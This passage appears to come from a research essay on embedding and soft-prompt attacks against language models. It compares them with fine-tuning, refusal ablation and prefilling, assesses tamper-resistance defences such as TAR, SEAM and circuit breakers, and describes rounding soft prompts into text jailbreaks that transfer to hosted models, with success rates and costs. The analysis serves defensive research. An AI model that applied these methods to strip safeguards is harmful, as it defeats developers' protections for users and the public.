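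To test whether the prefix was just too small, the researchers compared a 12-vector prefix with a LoRA that had the same number of trainable parameters. On the counting task, the LoRA reached 92 percent and the prefix 0 percent.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model things that a prefix can't, at least in small models, but it is weaker evidence about embedding attacks, because most of them don't use a prefix. Schwinn and colleagues put their soft prompt after the request. By the second layer, those vectors contain information from the request, so they no longer shift the output in a fixed direction. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may not hold in this case. It clearly doesn't hold for attacks that change the request's own vectors, because those attacks directly change the attention scores between those vectors.

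Even for prefixes, the limit applies only within one layer. If a prefix changes the output of the first layer, it changes the attention scores in the second, although Petrov and colleagues show that it has less control over them than fine-tuning does. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes did so more. The prefixes still performed badly, so changing attention patterns evidently isn't enough to make them as useful as fine-tuning.

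### Why soft prompts work so well anyway

Soft prompts often do as well as fine-tuning, which is surprising given how limited they are. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared the two methods on T5, a family of Google language models of different sizes. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the small models but matched it on models with billions of weights. One possible explanation is that a large model has already learned most of the skills that ordinary language tasks require, so a soft prompt only has to steer it towards the right one.

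*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proved mathematically that for any desired accuracy, there is a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that soft prompts can steer to imitate any function from a very broad class. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that much smaller models than people had thought can have this property.

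These proofs show that suitable models exist, but the models need specific weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that researchers designed those weights to make soft prompts work. It also points out that one construction would need a soft prompt with more numbers than atoms in the universe to memorise two short input-output pairs.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, largely answer the objection about special weights. They proved that the right soft prompt can make an untrained one-layer transformer with random weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. Such a model has learned nothing, so it isn't true in general that soft prompts only bring out what training put in.

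Their proof also makes clear where the ability comes from. Each vector in the soft prompt stores one worked example, an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$. Given a new input $x$, the attention step approximately computes

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)}$$

where $k(x, x_i)$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$. This is an average of the stored outputs in which the nearest examples count most. The model is looking up answers in the soft prompt, so whoever makes the soft prompt has to know the answers already.

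This also gets expensive quickly. Ignoring some slowly changing factors, the guaranteed error for the smoothest functions they consider shrinks like

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

where $n$ is the number of vectors and $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the input can vary. If $d$ is 2, halving the error takes 4 times as many vectors. If $d$ is 20, it takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048 times as many. Harmful requests surely vary in more than 20 ways.

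*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* also describes transformers that can memorise a set of examples if some of their weights are trained. No soft prompt of any length can make these transformers memorise the same examples. Fine-tuning can always do at least as much as a stored soft prompt, and in some models it can do more.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small models to predict coin flips, using coins with every possible bias. Such a model works out the bias from the flips it has seen, so a long run of flips in which a fifth are heads makes it expect a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors did this better than any run of six flips, and made the model's predictions essentially perfect.

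Then they tried to get the model to predict flips of a coin that lands heads either 20 percent or 80 percent of the time, with both biases equally likely. No sequence of flips can make a model predict this way if it initially allowed for every bias, because evidence narrows its estimate to one region, and an even mix of heads and tails only suggests a fair coin. Soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them perfect, even with 25 vectors, while full fine-tuning and LoRA both made them perfect.

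### Drawing out knowledge and adding it

Most attackers don't need the extra power of fine-tuning, because getting past a refusal only requires drawing out an ability the model already has. Petrov and colleagues see the success of text attacks as further evidence that safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them.

An embedding attack can make a model write something it never learned, but only if the attacker supplies the text. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fitted soft prompts to strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear nowhere in a model's training data. A single vector could make Llama models write 150 random characters, and ten vectors could make them write more than 400.

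This is less strange than it sounds. The researchers drew each character from a set of 94, so 150 characters contain about

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \text{ bits}$$

of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits. The vector carries the text into the model and the model writes it out again. An attacker who can do this with a dangerous recipe already has the recipe.

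Fine-tuning could matter more if the model really doesn't know the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge.

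O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

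They then attacked the models with text, including a universal string found with GCG and a prompt containing 16 solved questions. They also ran a latent-space attack, using 32 questions that weren't in the test to optimise changes to the model's internal states at five depths, from the first layer to almost the last. This attack could change more than an embedding attack, which changes only the input. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the version without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model tricks for choosing between options rather than uncovering hidden biology knowledge. That seems right, since hidden knowledge should have helped on both versions.

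Even fine-tuning, which can add knowledge, left the filtered models substantially ignorant of the biology removed from their training data. The researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of that kind of text for about 10,000 steps. Earlier defences, which train a finished model to suppress what it knows, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but had no effect on the filtered models, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

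Fine-tuning may still be able to teach a model biology. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training, and each run took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $70 at the earlier rate of $2 per GPU-hour. An attacker could afford to train for much longer, though finding enough of the right text might be harder. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of facts, so a model that passes it might still be of little help to someone in a laboratory.

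An attacker who has the text can also paste it into the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A defence that scrambles a model's internal states on dangerous topics made this attack much harder, but no model withstood fine-tuning and pasted text together. The researchers also note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help understanding it.

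So the extra power of fine-tuning matters to a fairly small group of attackers who want to teach a model something it doesn't know, have plenty of text on the subject, and need more than they would get by pasting in a few relevant pages.

### Testing a model without changing it

Because soft prompts are a weak way to teach a model, they are useful for finding out what it already knows. If a model answers questions about pathogens after a long fine-tuning run on biology papers, it may have learned the answers from the papers. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so if it is short and nobody has put the answers into it, a correct answer is better evidence that the model had the knowledge before the test. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks this way to recover facts from the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter.

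Soft prompts can also give a rough measure of how close a model is to some behaviour. The tester starts with one vector and adds more until the behaviour appears. A user might trigger the behaviour by accident with ordinary text if one vector is enough, but this is much less likely if it takes a hundred. Repeating the test on each new version of a model would show whether the behaviour is getting easier to trigger.

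A negative result would be useful too. Every text prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so if no soft prompt of a given length can produce a behaviour, no text of that length can either. But a search can fail even when a working soft prompt exists, so a tester should try several starting points before relying on a negative result. It is hard for a model to hide an ability from this kind of search, because the gradient comes from the same computation that produces the model's answers.

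The random strings show how such a test can go wrong. Chen, Xu and colleagues also used facts about invented authors, which an ordinary Llama 2 couldn't have known. They counted how many vectors it took to make the model write a given sentence about one of these authors. The average was 3.07 for the ordinary model, 2.95 for a copy trained on the facts, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for copies that had then gone through one of seven methods for forgetting them. These differences are no larger than chance would produce, so the count is not evidence of what each model knew.

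The researchers deliberately fitted each soft prompt to the exact sentence they were looking for, to show that the test was unreliable. A tester can do better by fitting one soft prompt to many questions and then using it on different ones, so that the vectors can't contain the answers. It also helps to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge, as Chen, Xu and colleagues did with the invented authors. If the soft prompt works equally well on both models, the test isn't measuring knowledge.

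Even testing an attack on questions that weren't used to fit it may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their latent-space attack, and it still seems to have picked up tricks for multiple-choice tests. They noticed only because they had a second version of the test that didn't show the answer options.

Developers also can't learn much from a soft prompt about what capabilities an attacker could add to a model. They have to try adding those capabilities themselves, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned its own malicious versions of gpt-oss-120b.

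## What if the model is built to resist fine-tuning?

Suppose that getting past a model's refusals takes 1 GPU-hour by ablation, 2 by an embedding attack and 5 by fine-tuning, and that any of the three would meet the attacker's needs. The attacker would choose ablation whether or not embedding attacks were available, so embedding attacks add no risk here.

Now suppose that the developer hardens the model. Ablation takes 50 hours, fine-tuning takes 500, and the embedding attack still takes 2. Without the embedding attack, the attacker would have to spend 50 hours, so

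$$\text{added risk} = 50 - 2 = 48 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Hardening the model against fine-tuning would raise the time an attacker needs from 1 hour to 50 if the embedding attack weren't available. The embedding attack is no better than before, but it lets the attacker succeed in 2 hours, so most of the added protection is lost.

Several things could reduce those 48 hours. Prefilling takes almost no computing, so the hardened model would have to resist that too for the difference to remain. One attacker could spend the 50 hours (about $100 at the earlier rate of $2 an hour) and upload the fine-tuned model for others to use. And if an ordinary open-weight model is just as capable, the attacker has no reason to attack the hardened one.

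These numbers are invented. A real defence would produce this situation only if it made both fine-tuning and ablation hard but left embedding attacks easy.

### How TAR and SEAM work

Two defences, TAR and SEAM, try to make refusals survive fine-tuning. TAR rehearses the attack. In each round of training, the developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less. As Kuo and colleagues set it out, TAR minimises

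$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights before the attack and $a(\theta)$ the weights after it. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks the developer simulates, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is high when the attacked model is more likely to give a harmful answer than a refusal. Another loss keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

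The attacks simulated during TAR training are short. The original TAR code simulates 64 steps at a time, according to Hossain and colleagues, and Kuo and colleagues simulated between 4 and 16 when they trained their own TAR models. A real attacker can train for as long as they like, on data the developer never thought of.

SEAM lets the attacker's training go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_o$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text, both with respect to the weights. A fine-tuning attacker moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_h$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

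$$-\eta\; g_h \cdot g_o = -\eta\, \lVert g_h \rVert\, \lVert g_o \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in opposing directions, $\cos\varphi$ is negative and the loss on ordinary text goes up. SEAM trains the model to make $\cos\varphi$ as low as possible, so that each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else. It also trains the model directly to give refusals and avoid harmful answers.

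A soft prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't trigger SEAM's trap. Abliteration changes the weights, but in a direction the attacker computes from the model's internal states, and there is no particular reason to expect that direction to align with $g_h$. TAR could in principle protect against attacks that weren't included in its training, if that training suppresses harmful answers so thoroughly that there is no easy way to recover them.

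### Does fine-tuning become expensive?

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested TAR, a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning, on Llama 3 8B with five fine-tuning attacks. The attacked model answered an average of 61.7 percent of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with more than 77 percent for models with other safeguards. TAR made the attacks less effective but did not come close to stopping them.

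In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested the model that TAR's developers published, searching 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack. The strongest attack reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.76, against 0.88 for the undefended Llama 3. Averaged over the malicious attacks, TAR refused 38 percent of requests and the undefended model refused 10 percent. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not fall on the other two.

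Four other hardened versions of Llama 3 did worse, refusing between 9 and 13 percent of requests after malicious attacks, about the same as the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also trained six further defences from their published recipes and found that none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

Some of these defences stop a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one fine-tuning attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of its examples harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned against this attack, cut the attack's score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. In the same experiment, a full-strength LoRA attack scored at least 0.82 against every version of Booster and TAR.

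This helps explain why defences look better in their developers' own tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argue in *One Step to the Side* (2026) that researchers have mostly tested these defences against fixed attacks, and that the defences fail once the attacker adapts. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

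Several hundred steps are cheap. The 10,000 steps in the data-filtering experiments took 34 GPU-hours on a 6.9-billion-weight model. At that rate, 500 steps take

$$\frac{500}{10{,}000} \times 34 = 1.7 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or about $3.40. The attacker may also have to look for settings that work. All 40 *TamperBench* trials at the maximum length of 1,024 steps would take about 140 GPU-hours, or $280, and most trials would be shorter. This is only a rough conversion, because the length of a step varies and testing each result takes time too. But it puts the price of fine-tuning a hardened 8-billion-weight model somewhere between a few dollars and a few hundred.

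Data filtering did withstand all 10,000 steps, but it gives embedding attacks no opening, since a short soft prompt can't supply the missing knowledge.

### What TAR costs the user

TAR also makes the model much less capable. The published TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for undefended Llama 3. Random guessing scores about 0.10. Part of the drop came from the 22 percent of responses in which the model didn't give a letter for its answer, although the question asked for one. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the answers more generously, the score rose only to 0.24.

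Other tests also show a loss of capability. TAR's developers report a drop of 1.7 points on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale. Kuo and colleagues made their own TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The ordinary model scored 68.0 percent and the SEAM version 63.0 percent.

An attacker can choose to attack a different model. Anyone who wants harmful answers from a model as capable as a TAR-trained Llama 3 can download the ordinary Llama 3, which is more capable, and remove its refusals in a minute or so. A hardened model's resistance therefore affects the added risk only if the model is more capable than every unhardened one the attacker could get. None of the hardened models tested here meets that condition. That would change if a developer hardened a leading model and released no ordinary version of it.

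### Does ablation become expensive?

Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could bypass TAR or SEAM without fine-tuning. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and attacked the resulting models with prefilling and abliteration. For abliteration, they edited one layer at a time at one of three strengths, which gives 96 settings across the model's 32 layers. They tried all 96 on each request and counted a success if any of them worked.

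In the main results, this search succeeded on 85 to 97 percent of requests against the ordinary model, 73 to 96 percent against SEAM, and 26 to 62 percent against TAR, depending on the benchmark. So SEAM gave very little protection against ablation, while TAR gave a good deal.

Someone who wants to use an altered model like any other has to pick one setting for all requests, which is much harder than finding a setting that works for each request separately. The table shows how the success rate depends on the number of settings. "Chosen" means that Kuo and colleagues picked the settings that did best on a separate set of requests.

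| Requests answered harmfully (%) | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation, 1 random setting | 1 chosen setting | 10 chosen settings | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2 | 6 | 4 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0 | 7 | 4 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4 | 13 | 13 | 30 | 52 | 62 or 68 |
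| TAR, HarmBench | 29 | 27 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 33 or 77 |

One random setting achieves almost nothing, but one well-chosen setting breaks SEAM on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, HarmBench, it works on 8 percent of requests, while the best five settings work on 90 percent, an odd jump that Kuo and colleagues don't explain. Against TAR, one chosen setting does nothing useful on BeaverTails and works on fewer than half of the requests on the other two. An attacker can still search through many settings, but then has to repeat the ablation search for each request, as with most embedding attacks.

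Two of the TAR figures appear twice because the paper gives two values for what should be the same search. For HarmBench, the main results list 33 percent, while the table on smaller searches and one in the appendix both list 77. A search of all 96 settings includes the best ten, which reached 61 percent, so the 33 can't come from the same experiment. If 77 is right, TAR failed on most of the benchmark, but if 33 is right, ablation barely raised the share of requests this TAR model answered harmfully, which was 29 percent with no attack.

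It is also strange that the defended model answered 29 percent of the HarmBench requests before any attack, when the ordinary model answered only 7 percent. Whatever the reason, the defence made the model less safe on this benchmark.

The choice of judge makes an even bigger difference. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, Kuo and colleagues used a judge built for that benchmark and recorded an 83 percent success rate for ablation against TAR, compared with 26 percent in the main results. The rates for SEAM and the ordinary model also rose, to 98 and 99 percent. TAR resisted ablation better than SEAM in both sets of results, but it's hard to say whether it stops most ablation attacks or only a few.

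TAR's protection also varies between models. Among models with one or two billion weights, ablation succeeded on 16 percent of BeaverTails requests for the TAR version of Llama, 26 percent for Qwen and 76 percent for Gemma. Kuo and colleagues suspect that TAR, where it works, does so by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After ablation, the internal states for the two kinds of request were furthest apart in a TAR model, closer in a SEAM model and overlapped most in the ordinary model. Models with greater separation also resisted the attack better, though the comparison covers only three models.

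Prefilling did little in these tests, never exceeding 20 percent even on the ordinary 8-billion-weight model. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request and did not try to improve it. The 2026 conference paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* combined prefilling with malicious standing instructions, and tested refusal ablation separately. Its three targets were Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM, a small model with safety built into its original training, and a 1-billion-weight Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. The attacks substantially increased the rate of harmful answers.

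Neither paper tested embedding attacks. Kuo and colleagues show that ablating SEAM still takes few resources, which rules it out as the hardened model in the example. TAR is a better candidate because one-off ablation seems to work badly on it, at least on Llama. But fine-tuning still works on TAR with modest resources, though the resulting model isn't very good.

### Circuit breakers and embedding attacks

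Most of the evidence about embedding attacks on hardened models concerns a different defence, called circuit breakers. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on defending models against abliteration, describes how it works. The developer trains a LoRA that pushes the model's internal states on harmful requests towards a "broken" target, for example one at right angles to the original states. A second loss term preserves the states on harmless requests. The training is meant to remove the states the model needs for a useful answer to a harmful request, even if an attacker gets it to start answering.

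Circuit breakers worked well against automated text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues tried three such attacks on circuit-breaker versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the best succeeded on 23.3 percent of requests for Mistral and none for Llama. They did not try the strongest text attack in their comparison, which had succeeded on every request for three ordinary models. That attack needs a handwritten template for each model, and nobody had published one for these two.

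The developers of circuit breakers reported that embedding attacks succeeded only 15.7 percent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected these rates were too low, because in other fields an attack that can change the input vectors without limit nearly always succeeds. They changed the attack to use a steadier form of gradient descent, start from a meaningful sentence, and generate 20 answers per request, any one of which could count as a success.

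| Requests answered harmfully (%) | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better search and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The better search and starting point needed no extra computing, so the original test had used a poor attack. The rest of the rise comes from extra attempts. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers that the judge had labelled harmful and found one mistake, and 20 that it had labelled harmless and found three.

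The later paper by Schwinn and colleagues confirms the 100 percent success rate. More worryingly, it reports that a single universal soft prompt, fitted to half of the requests, worked on 97.5 percent of the other half for Mistral and 96.25 percent for Llama. The figure for the ordinary Llama 2 was 91.6 percent, so circuit breakers seem to offer no protection against this attack.

It is less clear how much the attacker gains. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) also ran an embedding attack on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and scored the results with two judges. The attack's success rate was 90 percent with the HarmBench judge and 29 percent with the stricter StrongREJECT judge. For Mistral, the rates were 85 and 41 percent. If the StrongREJECT scores are right, many of the "harmful" answers were too vague or unconvincing to be much use,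 which is roughly what one would expect from a defence that scrambles the states behind a good answer. Schwinn and colleagues used the HarmBench judge, so their 100 percent success rate may include many such answers.

Circuit breakers therefore mostly stop the usual text attacks but not embedding attacks. They don't match the hardened model in the example, because they don't make fine-tuning any harder. In tests by TAR's developers, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on the circuit-breaker model to more than 77 percent, and in *TamperBench* the model refused about as rarely after malicious attacks as the undefended Llama did. Hand-written text may also work against circuit breakers, since Schwinn and Geisler mention outside testers who were getting past them with manual jailbreaks at the time.

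The example also takes for granted that the embedding attack is the cheap one. In *TamperBench* it was the expensive one, taking roughly seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. That is the cost of attacking a whole benchmark. If the researchers fitted a separate soft prompt to each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, then one fine-tuning run cost about as much as

$$\frac{313}{7.5} \approx 42$$

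soft prompts. An attacker with fewer than 42 requests would save computing by using soft prompts, provided that the first fine-tuning run worked. One who had to try 40 settings first would save on anything up to about 1,700 requests. So if hardening makes good fine-tuning settings harder to find, embedding attacks can add some risk for a lone attacker even though fine-tuning eventually succeeds. On an 8-billion-weight model, that saving is at most a few hundred dollars.

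### Does resistance to one attack carry over to another?

A universal soft prompt is equivalent to an edit of the token table, as the previous section showed. So a model that could withstand every small edit to its weights would also withstand every short universal soft prompt. Real defences are far weaker than that. Developers train the model against a few kinds of attack and hope that it will also resist the others.

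Kuo and colleagues' experiment with the BeaverTails judge lets us check this, because it tested each defence against both fine-tuning and ablation. Besides TAR and SEAM, it included Vaccine, which trains the model to stay safe when its embeddings are perturbed, and ART, Kuo and colleagues' own defence. ART trains against abliteration in much the same way that TAR trains against fine-tuning. At intervals during training, it finds the layer where removing the refusal direction does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less likely after that removal.

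| Llama 3.1 8B with | What the training rehearses | Harmful after fine-tuning (%) | Harmful after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | – | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | Harmful gradients | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 50.4 | 83 |
| Vaccine | Perturbed embeddings | 56.8 | 79 |
| ART | Ablation | 76.8 | 65 |
| TAR and ART | Fine-tuning and ablation | 43.0 | 67 |

ART made ablation much less effective but did not help against fine-tuning. TAR helped against both, though more against the attack it was trained to resist. Vaccine was trained against neither attack but reduced the effectiveness of both by about 20 points, which suggests that resistance to changes in the embeddings can carry over to changes in the weights.

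However, the fine-tuning attack in this experiment was weak. Of its 1,000 training examples, 900 were harmless film-review sentences, and nobody attacking a downloaded model needs to dilute their data like that. The comparison also makes fine-tuning look worse than ablation, because fine-tuning used a single group of settings while ablation was allowed any of 96 settings for each request.

Hossain and colleagues tested T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only the layers that matter most for safety, and their results are much less encouraging. They first checked that their copy worked. Against a fine-tuning attack in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, a Llama 2 model with T-Vaccine gave harmful answers only 7 percent of the time. Against the full *TamperBench* attacks, two Llama 3 models with T-Vaccine had average scores of at least 0.70. Both had also lost nearly all of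 their ability on MMLU-Pro, falling below 0.10, and often just copied out one of the worked examples in the prompt. (The developers of T-Vaccine had measured usefulness after further fine-tuning on a task, so they may never have intended the model to be used straight away.)

Latent adversarial training (LAT) similarly perturbs internal states during safety training. The published LAT model kept its exam score but was one of the four models that refused no more often than the undefended Llama after malicious attacks. Another was ReFAT, Yu and colleagues' training against refusal ablation. So resistance gained from perturbed embeddings, perturbed internal states or simulated ablation can slow down a weak fine-tuning attack, but it has not survived a strong one.

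Resistance to text attacks carries over to fine-tuning even less. The TAR paper also tested R2D2, a model trained to resist the text attack GCG. It withstood text attacks but failed after fine-tuning, as the circuit-breaker model did.

The example depends on whether resistance to fine-tuning carries over to embedding attacks, which is the point with the least evidence. *TamperBench* tested a soft prompt against TAR. The highest score that any of its nine attacks reached on that model was 0.76, so the soft prompt can't have scored higher than that. But the soft prompt was untuned, and Schwinn and Geisler's experiment shows how misleading a poorly tuned attack can be, so a low score would be weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

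The combination of TAR and ART comes closest in these studies to the hardened model in the example, because its training simulates both alternatives to an embedding attack, fine-tuning and ablation. Kuo and colleagues did not try an embedding attack on it. Finding out whether one would add risk would require spending the same number of GPU-hours searching for good settings for soft prompts, ablation and undiluted fine-tuning, then comparing how many useful answers each method gets. Fine-tuning already reached 43 percent with nine-tenths of its examples taken from film reviews.

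## Do embedding attacks threaten hosted models?

Attackers can't send an embedding attack to a hosted model that accepts only text, because the provider's software converts all input into vectors from its own embedding table. They might still get some use out of embedding attacks by converting the results into text, and some servers accept vectors directly.

### Turning vectors back into text

An attacker who has found a soft prompt on an open-weight model could replace each of its vectors with the nearest token in the vocabulary and send those tokens to a hosted model as text. This loses almost everything the search found. In gpt-oss-120b, a token is one choice out of 201,088, while a vector is 2,880 numbers of 16 bits each. For 20 positions, that is

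$$20 \times \log_2 201{,}088 \approx 352 \text{ bits} \quad \text{of text, against} \quad 20 \times 2{,}880 \times 16 = 921{,}600 \text{ bits} \quad \text{of vectors.}$$

If an attack moves the vectors only slightly, the nearest token to each is still the original one, and rounding gives back the request that the model refuses. This happened with Li and colleagues' attack. If the vectors end up far from every token, rounding moves them a long way, to words that may not have the same effect. Schwinn and colleagues rounded their soft prompts and found, as earlier researchers had, that the resulting text did not work as an attack.

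Cakar and colleagues narrow this gap by rounding gradually. At each position $i$, they give the model a weighted average of all the token vectors $E_v$ in the vocabulary,

$$e_i = \sum_v w_{i,v}\, E_v$$

where the weights $w_{i,v}$ add up to one. Early in the search, many tokens share the weight. As the search goes on, the method pushes the weight onto a single token, so that by the end each average is almost a real row of the table and rounding changes little.

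On Llama 2, this took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and succeeded at least as often. On Google's Gemma 3 models, it worked on 58 percent of requests to the model with 1 billion weights, 34 percent to the one with 4 billion, and none to the one with 12 billion. But in these figures, any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, a text string that scored 91 percent by this measure scored 1 percent with the HarmBench judge. The researchers did not test the attack on any hosted models.

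Such a search produces an ordinary text attack, which attackers can also make in other ways. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which strings that GCG found on small open models also worked on large closed ones. A faster search would let attackers find such strings with less compute, but it wouldn't give them a new way to attack a hosted model.

### Asking the attacked model to write jailbreaks

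Schwinn and colleagues also tried a less direct method, fitting a universal soft prompt for Llama 2 to half of the HarmBench requests and then having the attacked model write 200 text jailbreaks for each request in the other half. They report a success rate of 43.6 percent, compared with 0 percent without the soft prompt, when Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks. They conclude that embedding attacks could transfer to proprietary models.

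The experiment doesn't support the claim that embedding attacks threaten hosted models, because the paper never names the model that received the jailbreaks. The instruction to Llama 2 mentions only "another Large Language Model", and all the models the paper lists are open-weight. The target may well have been Llama 2 itself.

The 0 percent baseline is also less informative than it looks, because it reflects Llama 2's refusal to write jailbreaks, which an attacker could remove without an embedding attack. Struppek and colleagues, for example, used an abliterated copy of Gemma 3 to write their prefills. To show that the embedding attack adds anything, researchers would have to give an abliterated Llama 2 the same task and find that its jailbreaks worked less often than those written under the embedding attack.

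The attack used 200 tries per request. If a request counted as a success when at least one try worked, as elsewhere in the paper, and every try had the same independent chance of working, that chance was only about 0.3 percent. Some requests were probably much easier than others. But an attacker would need tens of thousands of tries to work through a hundred requests this way, and a hosted provider can count them and close the account.

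### Testing the prompts on hosted models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did test hosted models in *JailBound*. They first use a model they trained on about 100,000 labelled examples to turn each harmful request into a more innocent-looking jailbreak, such as a question about tax fraud from someone who says they are writing a compliance report. They then attack an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, by jointly optimising a soft prompt placed before this text and the vectors of the words that carry the harmful request.

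Their score $\mathcal{L}(e)$ goes up when agreeing openings become more likely and refusals less likely, and goes down as the vectors $e$ move away from their starting point. They run two searches, which maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(e) - \lambda \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(e) \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}(e) + \lambda \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(e) \rVert$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Subtracting the size of the gradient favours flat places, where a small change to the vectors hardly affects the score. Adding it favours steep places, where a small change matters a lot. Finally, they replace each vector $v$ with the token whose row $W_j$ in the table points most nearly in the same direction,

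$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_j \frac{v^{\top} W_j}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert W_j \rVert}$$

and send the resulting text to other models.

Rounding reduced the success rate much less here than it did for Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the average fell from 37.1 percent with the vectors to 30.3 percent with the text, probably because the attack started from a working jailbreak and stayed close to it, so much of the text could survive rounding unchanged. The flat search lost 5 points and the steep search lost 9, as expected, since flat regions tolerate small changes better. These differences are shaky, though, because the samples were probably very small. Seven of the twelve success rates behind them are exact seventeenths, such as 6 out of 17.

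The table gives the success rates on hosted models, using prompts that Wu and colleagues had optimised only on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Success on hosted models (%) | Flat search | Steep search | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
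| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

Text that began as an embedding attack can get harmful answers from hosted models, although all three providers now have newer models. Optimising 169 prompts took 3.6 GPU-hours, which costs about 4 cents per prompt at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes training the model that writes the starting text.

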